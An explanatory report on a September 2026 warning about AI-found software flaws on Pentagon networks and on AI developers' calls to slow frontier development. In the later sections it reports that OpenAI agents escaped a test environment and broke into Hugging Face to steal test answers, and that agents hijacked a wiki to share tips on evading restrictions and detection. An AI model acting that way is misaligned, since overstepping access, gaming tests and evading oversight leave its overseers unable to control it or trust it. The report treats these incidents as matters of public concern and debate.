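# Responses to the September 2026 warning about AI and the Pentagon's networks

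## The Pentagon's networks and how attackers use software flaws

US Army Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who commands the defense of the Pentagon's computer networks, warned on 10 September 2026 that decades of deferred maintenance had left them in "potential peril" now that artificial intelligence (AI) can find software flaws and combine them. The Washington Post reported the warning on 17 September. Raw Story's summary that morning, *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026), presented it alongside AI executives' calls for a slowdown and President Trump's dismissal of the alarm. Most of the statements reported as responses were made before the Post's story was published. For example, Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) that Trump had rejected a slowdown on 13 September.

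### The network and the commands responsible for it

The US military has long called its computer systems the Department of Defense Information Network, or DODIN. Despite its name, the DODIN is a collection of many connected networks that different organizations built for different purposes. The most detailed public count is in *What is the DoDIN and Why is It So Special?* (2024), an information sheet from JFHQ-DODIN, the headquarters that then defended the network. It lists more than 15,000 classified and unclassified networked and cloud environments around the world, about 4 million computers, 145,000 mobile devices and more than 3.2 million endpoints, meaning the laptops, phones and other devices at the edges of a network. These figures are approximate. Stanton has spoken of 3.5 million endpoints, according to *JFHQ-DODIN 10 Years On*, an article from AFCEA, a professional association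 for military communications.

The military uses this infrastructure to send orders to ground forces, operate weapon systems, refuel aircraft, handle payroll, run the shops on its bases and support schooling for service members' families. Gen. Joshua M. Rudd heads US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in computer networks. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), he told Congress that the operational plan of every combatant command depends on leaders' ability to send orders and share data securely. A combatant command is a headquarters that directs US forces in one region or for one function, such as transport.

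Forty-five organizations each own a part of the DODIN, and the commander or director of each is responsible for that part. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) provides much of what they share. It runs the long-distance backbone of undersea cables, land fiber and satellite links. It also runs gateways between the military's networks and the public internet, and managed ten of them in 2025. At the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *Defense of the Department of Defense Information Network* (2025), Stanton said that DISA designs, builds and operates the network under the direction of the department's chief information officer, while a separate military command defends it.

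That command is the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command (DCDC). Until 2025 it was called Joint Force Headquarters–Department of Defense Information Network, the JFHQ-DODIN of the information sheet. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth renamed it and raised its status in a memo of 28 May 2025, according to Mavica (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists it as one of two "subordinate unified commands" under US Cyber Command. DCDC has what the military calls directive authority over network operations and defense, so it can issue orders about threats and vulnerabilities across all 45 parts of the network. Most of the people who carry out those orders work for the organizations that own the parts. Stanton told the senators in 2025 that his headquarters must be able to send an order to the whole network knowing that the recipients are ready to carry it out.

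Stanton leads both DISA and the Cyber Defense Command. In *Statement for the Record*, Stanton (2026) defended this arrangement, arguing that it leaves no gap between those who build the network, those who operate it and those who defend it. Raw Story mistakenly described him as the head of the Army's cyber defense command. He is an Army officer, but the command serves the whole department, and the Army has its own cyber command.

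Estimates of the workforce vary widely. In *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress, counted about 440 organizations, 61,000 personnel and 9,500 contractors in the department's offensive and defensive cyberspace operations. AFCEA put the number of people who operate and defend the DODIN at 250,000 to 300,000. The two figures evidently cover different groups, and the larger one probably includes many people who keep ordinary office systems running. By either count, a large number of people under many separate chiefs maintain the network.

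Official papers from 2026 also use "Department of War", the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense, and "DoWIN" for the network. The systems themselves have not changed, and usage of the names varies. In his written testimony of March 2026, Stanton used the new name for the network and the old one for his command, while Rudd used the new one for both.

### Vulnerabilities, patches and exploit chains

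A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system's owner did not allow. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability, but it protects a system only once someone has installed it there. A zero-day is a vulnerability that someone finds or uses before the software's maker knows about it, so no patch exists (the maker has had zero days to prepare one). An exploit chain is several flaws, often minor ones, used in sequence to achieve a result that none of them allows alone.

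An invented example shows how these fit together. Suppose a military supply depot keeps a database of spare parts and the units that have ordered them. An error page on the depot's public website mistakenly displays the names of some internal systems. An old staff scheduling program has a flaw that lets an outsider who knows one of those names open a page meant for employees, though the page shows only shift times. The parts database accepts any request from the scheduling program, because whoever set it up years ago assumed that only employees could reach that program.

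An attacker who uses these flaws in sequence can read the database and learn which units are short of which parts. Each flaw looks harmless on its own. The error page reveals a few names, the scheduling program reveals a roster, and the database's permissive configuration does no damage unless an outsider gets into the network. A technician who ranked the depot's problems by severity would put all three near the bottom of the list.

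The depot can break the chain by installing a patch for the scheduling program, if the program's maker knows about the flaw and has issued one. If the maker doesn't know about the flaw, it is a zero-day and there is no patch to install, but the depot can still break the chain by correcting the error page or changing the database's settings. Fixing any one of the three weaknesses is enough, which helps the defender, but only a defender who has noticed that they are connected will think to spend an afternoon fixing one.

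Spotting which minor flaws can be combined into a serious attack is difficult because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of flaws. A network with 100 known minor flaws has 100 × 99 × 98, or 970,200, ordered sequences of three. Nearly all of them are useless to an attacker, and a skilled person can dismiss most quickly, but finding the few that work has traditionally taken expertise and patience. Raw Story reported that Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, described AI tools that let attackers combine minor flaws into major breaches, which once only elite hackers could do.

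The Pentagon's main structural defense against such sequences is "zero trust", a network design that checks the user and the device at each request instead of checking once at the entrance and trusting everyone inside. In the depot, zero trust would remove the third link by stopping the database from accepting a request merely because of where it came from. DISA's version, Thunderdome, verifies the user's identity and the device's security, decides which resources the user may reach, and repeats the check each time the user tries to reach another. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's 2025 hearing, Stanton said that someone could still get in and that the network would "never be 100 percent secure", but that an intruder would face a new check at every step and would leave a record.

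The department is also adopting zero trust faster in some systems than in others. Its deadline for reaching a "target level" is the end of fiscal year 2027. Sen. Mike Rounds, who chaired the hearing, cited 2030 as the date for full implementation in operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment) and 2035 for weapon systems. The machines that are hardest to replace may therefore be among the last to get this protection, and until then their safety depends more heavily on patching.

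### Why old systems stay unpatched

Money is part of the reason. Opening a hearing in March 2026, Rounds said that defense information technology budgets had long been the "bill payer", cut so that the department could fund more immediate priorities. He described the result as technical debt "of historic proportions" in both hardware and software (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations*, 2026). Technical debt is the work that accumulates when an organization puts off upgrades. Like financial debt, it grows with delay, because each new program that engineers build on top of an old one will also need changes when they replace the old one.

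Even with money available, there may be no patch to install, because makers stop writing patches for a product after a limited number of years. A flaw discovered after that stays open unless the customer pays for special support, isolates the machine or replaces the product. Replacement can be a large project, since the old program may run only on old hardware and other programs may rely on its quirks. Attackers can keep studying a product long after its maker stops supporting it.

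Installing a patch often means restarting a machine or taking a service offline, which a headquarters cannot do while directing a battle. At the time of the March 2026 hearing, US forces were fighting in the Middle East in Operation Epic Fury. Stanton told the committee that staff from DISA and the Cyber Defense Command met every day to establish which parts of the network were still running and how to route around problems, sometimes by leasing a new circuit at short notice. He also said that forces never rely on a single path for their communications. Spare paths make it easier to take a cable or relay station out of service for repair, but they help much less when patching a computer inside a weapon or a database that exists in only one place.

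A patch or settings change that fixes one program can break another, because programs depend on each other in ways that nobody may have written down. In the depot, tightening the database's settings might cut off a legitimate ordering system that had used the same route for years. The consequences can be worse on a military network. Stanton's example in DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026) is a configuration change that severs the radio link of an infantryman under fire. An administrator who cannot rule out such an effect has a sound reason to wait, but when thousands wait, the whole network stays exposed.

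Approval also takes time, and delays keep old, vulnerable software in service. New software needs an "authority to operate", a formal acceptance of the risk it brings, before it may run on the department's networks. Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2026 that parts of the department found it very difficult to reuse each other's security tests. She called the wider framework for managing such risks broken, fragmented and static, and wanted to automate more of the checking. Sen. Jacky Rosen, a former programmer, cautioned that haste is also risky, because bad code that enters a fast-moving system can copy itself across the network before anyone catches the error.

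Stanton's preferred remedy is to make the network less varied. If thousands of offices use the same equipment with the same settings, engineers can test a patch once and have some confidence that it will behave the same way everywhere. DISA has been moving defense agencies that used to run their own networks onto a common one, DoDNet, and Stanton testified that it had transferred more than 40,000 users and 300 sites by March 2026. That is a small share of a network with millions of devices. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) quoted him in November asking an audience to imagine the second- and third-order effects of an automated change in the systems they ran. Stanton argued that unless the department reduces that complexity, it cannot automate its configuration changes, and that without automation it will fall behind attackers who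 use AI.

Uniformity has a drawback, which Stanton's own 2025 testimony touches on. An attacker who finds a flaw in a technology can exploit it wherever the military has deployed that technology, while in a varied network the attacker may have to start again in each part. The case for standardization therefore depends on the department actually using it to patch faster.

### AI agents and the cost of finding flaws

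A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. An agent with access to the depot's systems could examine them, test whether one weakness leads to another, and change its approach when an attempt fails, whereas a chatbot might explain what an exploit chain is. Agents sometimes exceed the limits their developers intend. During internal testing, OpenAI models reportedly broke into a data pipeline at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanton described the incident to Harper as "eye-opening" for people who work in cyber defense.

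Finding software flaws and ways to combine them used to take many hours of work by scarce specialists. An AI agent replaces much of that work with computing time, which an attacker can buy in quantity and use against many targets at once. Defenders can run the same search on their own systems, but for every flaw it finds they still need a patch or a new setting, a test of what else the change might break, and a time when the machine can be taken offline.

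## What the cyber defense commander said on 10 September 2026

Stanton gave the warning at the Billington CyberSecurity Summit, an annual conference in Washington. According to DefenseScoop, which published the fullest account of the speech that afternoon, Stanton said the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades and had failed to treat them as weapon systems. He said attackers could now use AI to chain minor flaws together, and that the number of zero-days had grown tenfold. He also described what he wanted done, including the conditions under which he would allow AI agents onto the network.

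### Deferred maintenance and minor flaws

Stanton, a former infantry officer, based his argument on readiness, the military's term for whether a unit and its equipment are fit to fight. He said everyone in the military understands the readiness of a tank, an aircraft or a ship, but the department had not thought of its network and data in that way "over the past three decades". It had "postponed and deferred" their upkeep, a practice he said would end.

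A tank with a broken engine doesn't move, so its crew reports it and somebody orders the part, but a server with an outdated operating system keeps working, so its owner can postpone the upgrade for years without anyone noticing a loss of readiness. DefenseScoop gave no figure for the resulting backlog.

Stanton said that security staff used to concentrate on critical vulnerabilities, but that AI makes it possible to chain "seemingly insignificant vulnerabilities" to achieve an effect. If he is right, the old backlog of unfixed flaws is more dangerous now than when it built up, because short-staffed offices fixed their worst flaws first and put off the minor ones, which an AI agent can now search. Stanton compared attackers to a ground force looking for a way through the enemy's positions, and called the ways they could use agents "mind-boggling in terms of the complexity".

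Stanton had sounded more confident six months earlier, in written testimony for the Senate Armed Services Committee's March hearing. He called the network a "critical weapons system" and readiness a "non-negotiable" priority, and he described programs under way to standardize systems and train staff. He did not mention deferred maintenance or give any count of zero-days. He mentioned artificial intelligence twice, both times as a tool for US forces. DISA was using it to spot malware that nobody had seen before, and staff were learning to work with it. He wrote that automated hostile activity against the network was constant, but that defenses at the boundary with the internet stopped many automated threats.

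Part of the difference comes from the occasion. In testimony, a commander describes his programs to the people who fund them, and at that hearing the chairman, Rounds, rather than Stanton, spoke of a historic technical debt. Still, Stanton had called the network a weapon system in March, and by September he was saying in public that the department had failed for decades to treat it as one. He was also describing AI as a tool for attackers too. He had made part of this argument on 20 August at TechNet Augusta, a military technology conference in Georgia. Alliance for Fort Gordon's *DISA director at TechNet Augusta* (2026) summarized that speech as a call to stop treating networks as static IT infrastructure and to command them as weapon systems.

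### Testing the tenfold figure

Stanton said that zero-days had multiplied "by a factor of ten" and "that's what we're up against currently". DefenseScoop's report of the claim gives no starting date, count or published source. It is also unclear whether he meant only the zero-days that attackers had used or all those that anyone had found, which researchers count separately.

The broadest public count covers publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, each of which gets a number in a catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the entries in its National Vulnerability Database and adds details such as severity scores. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) quoted NIST on the growth in submissions up to 2025, and SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability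 Database to risk-based triage* (2026) gave a figure for early 2026.

Attackers are known to have exploited far fewer vulnerabilities. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts the zero-days among these up to the end of 2025. It was written for Google's Threat Intelligence Group, a team that tracks hackers. The group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, after the speech, gives newer figures. Greig (2026) summarized them in *Google*, an article for the news site The Record.

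| Measure | Periods compared | Later figure as a multiple of the earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws submitted to the US database | 2020 and 2025 | 3.6 | Help Net Security |
| Flaws submitted to the US database | First quarter of 2025 and of 2026 | Just over 1.3 at most | SiliconANGLE |
| Flaws disclosed in a month | January 2026 (5,045) and August 2026 (10,740) | 2.1 | Greig |
| Exploited flaws of all kinds, monthly average | 2025 (127 in the year) and January to August 2026 (141) | 1.7 | Greig |
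| Exploited zero-days | 2024 (78) and 2025 (90) | 1.2 | Charrier and colleagues |

Stanton's claim is furthest from the published counts if it referred to zero-days that attackers had used. Google counted between 60 and 100 of these a year from 2021 to 2025, with a record 100 in 2023. A tenfold rise from 2025 would mean 900 in a year. Google knew of only 141 exploited vulnerabilities of every kind in the first eight months of 2026. Even if all of them had been zero-days, the monthly rate would have been less than two and a half times that of 2025. Google described attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

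Stanton may have meant all newly found flaws. In a loose sense, most flaws are zero-days when they are discovered, so the nearest public measure would be the number of disclosures. In July, Claims Journal's *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* (2026) reported that the year was on course for roughly double the 2025 total. Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) reported that the year's count passed 100,000 in November. Combining the growth in submissions from 2020 to 2025 with a doubling in 2026 gives an increase of about seven times in six years. That is close to Stanton's figure, but he did not mention a six-year period, and much of the growth came before 2026. Some of the growth may also reflect more diligent reporting. Epoch AI's data page *Cyber vulnerabilities* tracks the counts since 2020 and breaks them down by reporting organization.

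Stanton could also have had unpublished numbers in mind. People who find a flaw commonly tell the product's maker first and publish the details once a patch is ready, so a sudden rise in discoveries by AI would take time to show up in the public catalog. His command may also keep its own counts. Public data cannot rule out a tenfold increase in unpublished discoveries. He may also have meant "order of magnitude" as a figure of speech. Until he or the department publishes a basis for the number, readers can conclude little from it except that he thinks the problem has grown a great deal.

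None of these counts measures how many vulnerabilities the Pentagon's own systems contain, and the department has published no such figure. The catalog lists each flaw once, so a flaw in a program installed on 200,000 Pentagon computers would be one entry, even though the department would have to patch 200,000 machines. The catalog also lists flaws in products that the department doesn't own, which don't affect it. Finding a flaw doesn't add one to a network. A mistake that a programmer made in 1998 has been there ever since, but once an AI model finds it, somebody can exploit or fix it.

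Google's findings support the speech's argument against deferred maintenance better than they support the tenfold figure. Much of the recent exploitation involves n-days, vulnerabilities that the maker has already disclosed and patched. An attacker can find the original flaw by comparing the program before and after the patch. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst in the Google group, told Greig that attackers may find it easier to automate this work with AI than to discover new zero-days. An organization that installs a patch at once is safe from attacks built on that patch, while waiting six months gives attackers that long to build one. Prompt patching offers no such protection against zero-days, so the argument against deferred maintenance is strongest for n-days, which Stanton's figure leaves out.

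The same flood of disclosures makes it harder to decide what to patch first. NIST had struggled for more than two years to add descriptions, severity scores and lists of affected products to new entries. In April 2026 it stopped trying to analyze every entry and began to focus on the most dangerous flaws. That is a sensible response to the volume, but if Stanton is right about chaining, the minor flaws that will now get the least official analysis matter more than they used to. Abdullahi advised security teams to look beyond severity scores and ask whether attackers are using a flaw, how exposed the affected machine is, and what the organization would lose if that machine were compromised. To do this, the Pentagon needs an up-to-date record of what runs on thousands of networks.

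### How the claim changed in retelling

The figure reached a wider public in altered form on 17 September, when Raw Story, drawing on that morning's Washington Post story, wrote that AI had caused a "tenfold" spike in vulnerabilities "across the Pentagon's aging computer networks". In DefenseScoop's account, Stanton spoke of zero-days and did not say that they were in the Pentagon's systems. Raw Story also wrote that those systems had gone nearly 30 years without major upgrades. Stanton's complaint was that the department had deferred maintenance over three decades, but it could still have made many upgrades in that time. His March testimony listed several under way, including new equipment for the long-distance network.

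Raw Story's article gave the impression that the Pentagon had found ten times as many flaws in its own computers. A few hours later, the Israeli broadcaster i24NEWS reported the increase as a forecast. Its article, *30 Years of Neglect* (2026), said that a Pentagon "Cybersecurity Agency" had "predicted a 10X increase" in vulnerabilities as AI developed. The article also described zero-day attacks as intrusions that need immediate intervention, without mentioning their defining feature, the lack of a fix. It quoted Stanton's best-known sentence, "No more", as "This ends now", perhaps because someone had translated it out of English and back.

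### The Government Accountability Office's review of 24 programs

To support the warning, Raw Story cited a 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reporting that two of 24 Pentagon IT programs had no cybersecurity risk strategy "at all" and four had no plans for stronger defenses. Both numbers are correct, but the review, *IT Systems Annual Assessment* (2025), covered only the department's 24 major IT *business* programs, which handle areas such as pay, health care, finance, supplies and contracting. The department planned to spend $10.9 billion on these programs over three years. It requested about $64 billion for all its IT and cyber activities in fiscal year 2025 alone, so the programs are a small part of the total. The review did not examine the networks that carry orders to troops, and a separate GAO report covered weapons.

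The GAO sent a questionnaire to the 24 program offices in September 2024 and followed up until March 2025. It tested the questions on one program beforehand and checked selected answers against documents and interviews, but it did not validate every answer. The findings therefore rely largely on the offices' own answers, which were about a year and a half old when Stanton spoke.

Two of the 24 programs lacked an approved strategy, which the department's rules require. One expected approval by December 2025, and the other had set no date. This was an improvement on the ten programs the GAO had found without an approved strategy in 2022 and the six it found in each of the next two years. Because the GAO did not evaluate the content of the strategies, its count is weak evidence of how secure the other 22 programs are.

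The "stronger defenses" were zero trust, a design that checks each request separately. Fourteen programs said they were putting it in place to varying extents, and six said they planned to. Four had no plans, despite the department's 2027 deadline. One of these was relying on a larger organization's strategy, so its lack of a separate plan may mean little. A table in the GAO's summary shows 20 of the 24 programs as implementing zero trust, including the six that only planned to.

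The review contains better evidence of deferred maintenance than the two numbers that made the news. The department sets dates for retiring or replacing its old business systems and aims to meet all of them each year. It reported achieving 40 percent of that goal in fiscal year 2023 and 67 percent in 2024. A system that stays in service past its planned retirement needs patching for longer. Fourteen of the 24 program offices cited budget constraints, the most common difficulty they named. This fits what Rounds told his committee about IT budgets paying for other priorities. The GAO did not measure how quickly any program installs patches, so its review can't confirm Stanton's claim directly.

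### Stanton's remedies and his conditions for AI agents

Stanton told the Billington audience that cyber operators could no longer put off installing patches or upgrading to new versions of operating systems. He wanted them to work on standard equipment, as tank and aircraft crews do, and to train on it the way combat troops train with their weapons.

Stanton talked more about training at another conference in November. Harper quoted him asking whether anyone in the audience had operated a zero-trust network. Somebody has to set up its firewalls, divide the network into small segments and write the rules for who may reach what. Stanton said that giving such a system to a combatant command and expecting good results without training was "a dream".

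Stanton also explained how he wanted to divide responsibility for risk. During a battle, a corps commander, who leads tens of thousands of soldiers, might decide to accept data from a doubtful source. Stanton would allow that within the commander's own area. Any data leaving that area for the rest of SIPRNet, the military's network for secret information, would first have to pass a security check, to keep the risk from spreading. The arrangement works only if staff on both sides of the boundary know how to run it.

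The commander told the Billington summit that "static defenses" would not work against attackers who use AI, and that the military must automate its cyber work. But he said he would not let anyone release an AI agent on his network without knowing what it was doing. He asked his listeners whether they could code and whether they understood "sequence, selection and iteration", the basic patterns of programming in which steps run in order, depend on a choice, or repeat. He also asked whether they understood ports and protocols, the numbered channels and shared rules that computers use to communicate. He said people who answered no did not have the fundamentals.

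Stanton's reason was that an infantryman's radio might go dead under fire if an agent changed the wrong setting, which he called "an unacceptable risk". He had made the same point in August, when he spoke of needing controls "in order to bound risk", according to AFCEA's *DISA's Stanton*. In September he suggested, as one precaution, trying changes first on a digital twin, a software copy of the network on which operators can watch the effects before they change the real one.

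These conditions will slow the defenders down. An attacker's agent can break a machine and move on to the next, while a defender's agent has to avoid breaking anything that troops depend on. People must also understand each change, and they work more slowly than the software that proposes it. A digital twin would help only as far as it matches the real network, and it is hard to keep accurate when dozens of organizations maintain their own parts in their own ways. Stanton's answer of standardizing first is sound, but judging by the retirement figures in the GAO's review, the work will probably take years, and attackers can use agents in the meantime.

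DefenseScoop's account of the September speech contains no call to slow the development of AI. Stanton's written testimony in March doesn't contain one either, and neither does Harper's report of his November speech, in which he said he wanted the military to conduct its own defense "agentically". He told Harper that the Hugging Face break-in had reinforced the department's existing approach. He thought the Pentagon needed no separate defenses against a commercial AI model that escapes its developer's control, because the measures that keep out an attacker's AI would keep that one out too. Raw Story and i24NEWS both mentioned a slowdown in their articles about the warning, but attributed the idea to Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

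## The calls to slow AI development, January to 12 September 2026

In January, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that a slowdown in AI development could not work. On Saturday 12 September, two days after Stanton's speech and five days before the Post's story, he published a call for one. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call within hours. Amodei based it on two developments from that summer, neither of which concerned the Pentagon's networks.

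### Amodei's position from January to June

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) set out the dangers he expected from powerful AI. The 20,000-word essay appeared on 26 January, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Amodei called the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for a powerful model is simple and needs little beyond data and computing power. He also argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian states would carry on, because AI was worth so much to them economically and militarily and nobody could make them stop.

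Anthropic's position had softened by early June. Quartz (2026) reported on a long post by Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research arm. They wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of frontier models, so that society and safety research could keep up. Clark told CNN that his situation was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. He and Favaro did not yet ask anyone to slow or pause development.

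Amodei himself called for binding regulation that month. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, the government could block or deter the model's deployment. Amodei compared this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. He wanted the government's power limited to the four risks, with protections against political favoritism. Developers would also have to guard their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

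This fell short of a slowdown. The power Amodei described applied to deployment, so a company that failed the tests could apparently keep using its model internally, including to build the next one. But he wrote that more aggressive measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than airplanes.

His main evidence in June was about cyberattacks. He cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as proof that frontier models could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and "national security". The mention of national security was the closest his case for testing came to the subject of Stanton's speech.

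### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI developers published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, listed Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signers. Signature counts vary, probably because people kept adding their names. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, gave 1,134, while IFP, a think tank that later published policy recommendations on the subject, gave more than 1,300.

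The signers wanted Washington to back work with other countries on tools, both technical and institutional, for controlling the speed of "automated AI development". They said the world lacked these tools. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but were concerned about where the technology was heading.

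They were most concerned about AI that designs its own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. If each generation of models builds the next faster than people can follow, a fault in one generation may pass to its successors before anyone notices. Of these faults, researchers worry most about failures of alignment, the work of making a model's behavior match its developers' intentions.

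Experts told Nolan that the signers had turned to the government because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals and cannot check whether the others have slowed. The government was already delaying some models that summer, though with few published rules. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of one of its models. These orders affected the release of particular models, whereas the signers wanted a way to control the speed of the whole field.

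### The agent incidents and the resignations

The letter came after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in earlier in July. Two OpenAI models had left an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Researchers later found an earlier episode that OpenAI had not made public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used its pages to trade tips on avoiding restrictions and detection. Anthropic has also acknowledged incidents, which Amodei called similar but less severe.

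People disagreed about what the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI said its models had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, mentioned researchers who thought the word "rogue" made the AI sound too human, since it was pursuing a goal that people had set. Amodei described a swarm of agents that behaved like a fanatical group, with some sacrificing themselves for the others' success. These descriptions are compatible, but they imply different remedies. If the problem was one badly isolated test, OpenAI could fix it by isolating its tests better. If agents trained to succeed by any means tend to behave this way, every developer has the problem, and it gets worse as the agents become more capable.

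Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent a total of three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic in the same week as Stanton's speech. Some reports date the announcement to 7 September, but he probably made it on Tuesday 8 September, the date given in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). The ID of his X post, which encodes the time of posting, corresponds to 00:04 GMT on 9 September, or the evening of 8 September in the United States.

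Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. He predicted systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. According to Stanciuc, Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate for the competitive pressure around it, but did not accuse them of faking it. He also said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

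Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the search for one was not clearly on track. The percentage is a personal judgment, since there is no record of comparable events from which to calculate it. His statement about the missing plan is stronger evidence, because he leads that work and had little to gain by admitting it.

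That week, Pachocki said that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up its models at maximum speed. On 11 September Joe Benton, who had left an Anthropic safety team, wrote that many safety researchers felt their companies were trapped in a race. They thought that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, but that they might take part in enormous harm if they continued.

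### Amodei's reasons on 12 September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI developers must slow improvements to their models' capabilities. He said this did not mean halting training or technical progress, and that progress would still seem fast. Under his proposal, companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

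He gave no end date. He wrote that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", and they used that time well, they could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. The outline of his plan calls for limits on "unchecked" progress but doesn't set a number, such as a maximum amount of computing power or a minimum interval between models, so developers who agreed with it would still have to negotiate how much to slow down.

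The essay reversed much of what Amodei had written in January. *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (Puel, 2026), an introduction to a Spanish translation, called it a turning point. Amodei's first reason for the change was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He called the speed a "warning sign that we need to slow down" in a CBS News interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026).

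His other reason was the Hugging Face incident. He conceded that it had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could be catastrophic. Within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), he said, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Amodei presented the forecast as a worry rather than a calculation. It assumes that capabilities keep rising at the summer's rate and that alignment does not improve.

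He also explained why he had not supported a pause when others proposed one in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little from studying them, which he compared to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his view, current models have faults that researchers can observe and learn to correct, so extra time is worth having.

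Cyberattack was thus central to the call, but defending military networks was not among Amodei's two reasons, although an internet-wide botnet would also trouble the Pentagon. Stanton spoke of attackers who use AI agents to search for a way in, while Amodei's second reason concerned agents that attack without being ordered to. Amodei also listed the misuse of AI for cyberattacks among the technology's general risks, and on 10 September, the day Stanton spoke, Anthropic said it had blocked people from using its models for that purpose.

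### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's plan has three parts, and he wrote that the industry and governments need not complete them in order. Anthropic immediately adopted the part on compliance. Under it, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Amodei's example was METR, an organization that tests AI models. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Assessing the training process matters if the danger is AI building AI, because much of that work would happen before any model reached the public.

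Anthropic would give the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and permissions close to those of its own risk staff, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. The evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Amodei called this step the key to verifying any agreement on pace and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

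Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, rejected the comparison with bank supervision in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), arguing that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds that a company has broken a promise can say so publicly, but cannot fine the company or stop a training run. Karpf is right about the voluntary version. Amodei's essay offers a partial reply, since he also called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and his June proposal would have let the government block a dangerous model. Evaluators with inside access would look much more like bank supervisors if a regulator with that power backed them, but on 12 September Anthropic could provide only the access.

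David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and chairs the president's council of science advisers, questioned the independence of METR, one of the evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The evaluators' right to publish freely is a good safeguard against censorship, but it doesn't settle who pays them, who chooses them or who can withdraw their badges. A law could settle those matters better than a company's promise.

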